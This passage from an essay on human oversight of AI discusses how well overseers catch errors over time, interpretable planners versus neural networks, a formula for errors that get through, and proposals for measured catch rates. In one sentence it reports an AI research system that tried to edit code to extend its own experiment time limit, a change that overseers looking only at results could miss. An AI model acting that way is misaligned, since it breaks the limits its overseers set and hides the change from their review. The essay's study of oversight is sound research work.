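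Even a good result may not last. A supervisor who catches 60% of planted errors in the first week may catch far fewer after six months with a robot that is almost always right. Existing research provides little evidence on this. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on overseeing AI is either theoretical or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

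Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, reach a similar view from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They argue that overseers need to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, control it and intervene in time. A stop button is no use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh describe an AI research system that reached a time limit on its experiments and tried to change the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments run faster. Someone who looked only at the results could easily have missed this. They also warn that overseers may take the blame for failures they had no real power to prevent. (Passi is an author of both papers, so the two are not independent.)

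Langer and colleagues are more hopeful. In their seminar report, they treat oversight as something people can design, measure and improve, though only through repeated attempts. An organisation would try one arrangement, record how many errors overseers detect and override, and then compare it with another. The best argument for this view is that oversight fails under particular conditions, and changing them can change the result. In the maze experiments, for instance, people accepted far fewer wrong answers to hard mazes when they could see the AI's path. The seminar also drew on older research into how people deal with imperfect automation, which suggests that many of the problems are not new. But the seminar mainly produced a framework, which doesn't show that any arrangement keeps working in daily use.

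The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since both accept that assigning a person to oversee an AI isn't enough. Langer also co-authored the heart-sound trial, in which physicians missed many of the AI's errors. Mitchell and colleagues still want human oversight, and they recommend deliberate pauses, rotating overseers and measures to preserve the overseers' skills.

They differ mainly over how well a good arrangement would still work after months with a system that seldom fails. Planting errors and tracking how many people catch could help answer this. If catch rates kept falling despite rotation, training and explanations that people can check, the argument against current designs would extend to any reliance on human oversight of reliable systems. If catch rates held steady, that would support Langer and colleagues.

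A long study would also have to look at motivation. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) reports a three-month study of oversight in everyday work, including how the job changed. It notes that overseers may feel useless if a highly accurate system leaves them little to contribute.

The evidence so far supports the critics' account of current practice, but it doesn't show that better arrangements must fail. Anyone who counts a human overseer as a safeguard should have to show how many errors that person catches.

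### Requiring systems that people can check

The law could require planners wherever mistakes are serious and engineers can write the problem down. Article 14 does not go that far. It requires that overseers be able to interpret a system's output with the tools available, but leaves the choice of system to the provider.

Planners also make it easier to prevent repeated mistakes. When a supervisor finds that the closure notice is out of date, someone can correct that fact, and every later plan will take it into account. Overruling a neural network corrects only one trip, and the network will keep turning left by default until somebody retrains it.

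The main argument on the other side is that systems that are harder to explain can perform better. Neural networks can do things that nobody knows how to write as rules, such as recognising a bed in a camera image. Mitchell and colleagues note that the techniques that made predictions more accurate also made systems harder to explain. Even on formal planning tasks, where planners should be strongest, the best language model that Corrêa and colleagues tested solved slightly more tasks than the best planner. A system that makes fewer mistakes could be safer even if people catch a smaller share of them.

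How much fewer depends on the catch rates. If a system is wrong in a share e of its decisions and overseers catch a share H of those errors, the share of decisions that are wrong and get through is

e(1 − H)

Suppose a learned policy is wrong 2% of the time and supervisors catch 20% of its errors, so 1.6% of its decisions are uncaught errors. Assuming the errors are equally serious, a planner that is wrong 3% of the time is safer only if supervisors catch more than 47% of its errors, and one that is wrong 5% of the time only if they catch more than 68%. Catch rates this high seem possible when an explanation gives a fact that is easy to check, but less so for detours. Few experiments, if any, have measured the error rates and catch rates of both systems on the same task.

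Defenders of learned models also argue that developers can expose the reasons behind a model's decisions with little loss in performance. CW-Net, the driving network with a layer of named concepts, did about as well as leading algorithms. This weakens the case for requiring planners. But overseers also have to be able to check the reasons, and most explanations of neural networks in the earlier experiments did little to help people catch errors.

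Developers could also let a neural network propose a plan and have a simple program check it, as Corrêa and colleagues did. For a hospital route, the program could use distance labels to confirm that no shorter route exists on the map. The supervisor would then not have to understand the network, and could concentrate on whether the map is up to date and routes are scored the way the hospital wants. But this works only if someone can write down what makes a decision right, which would be possible for routes through corridors but not for interpreting heart sounds.

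It would therefore make more sense to require measured results than to require planners, and to allow any system that does well enough. The results would include how often overseers catch obvious errors, how often they catch detours, and how often they raise false alarms. If engineers can write the problem down, a provider who chooses an unreadable system should have to show that it makes few enough mistakes to compensate for the ones overseers miss. If overseers can't catch a system's errors, human oversight shouldn't count as one of its safeguards, and the system needs another, such as the emergency brake that stopped Motional's car in front of the cyclist.
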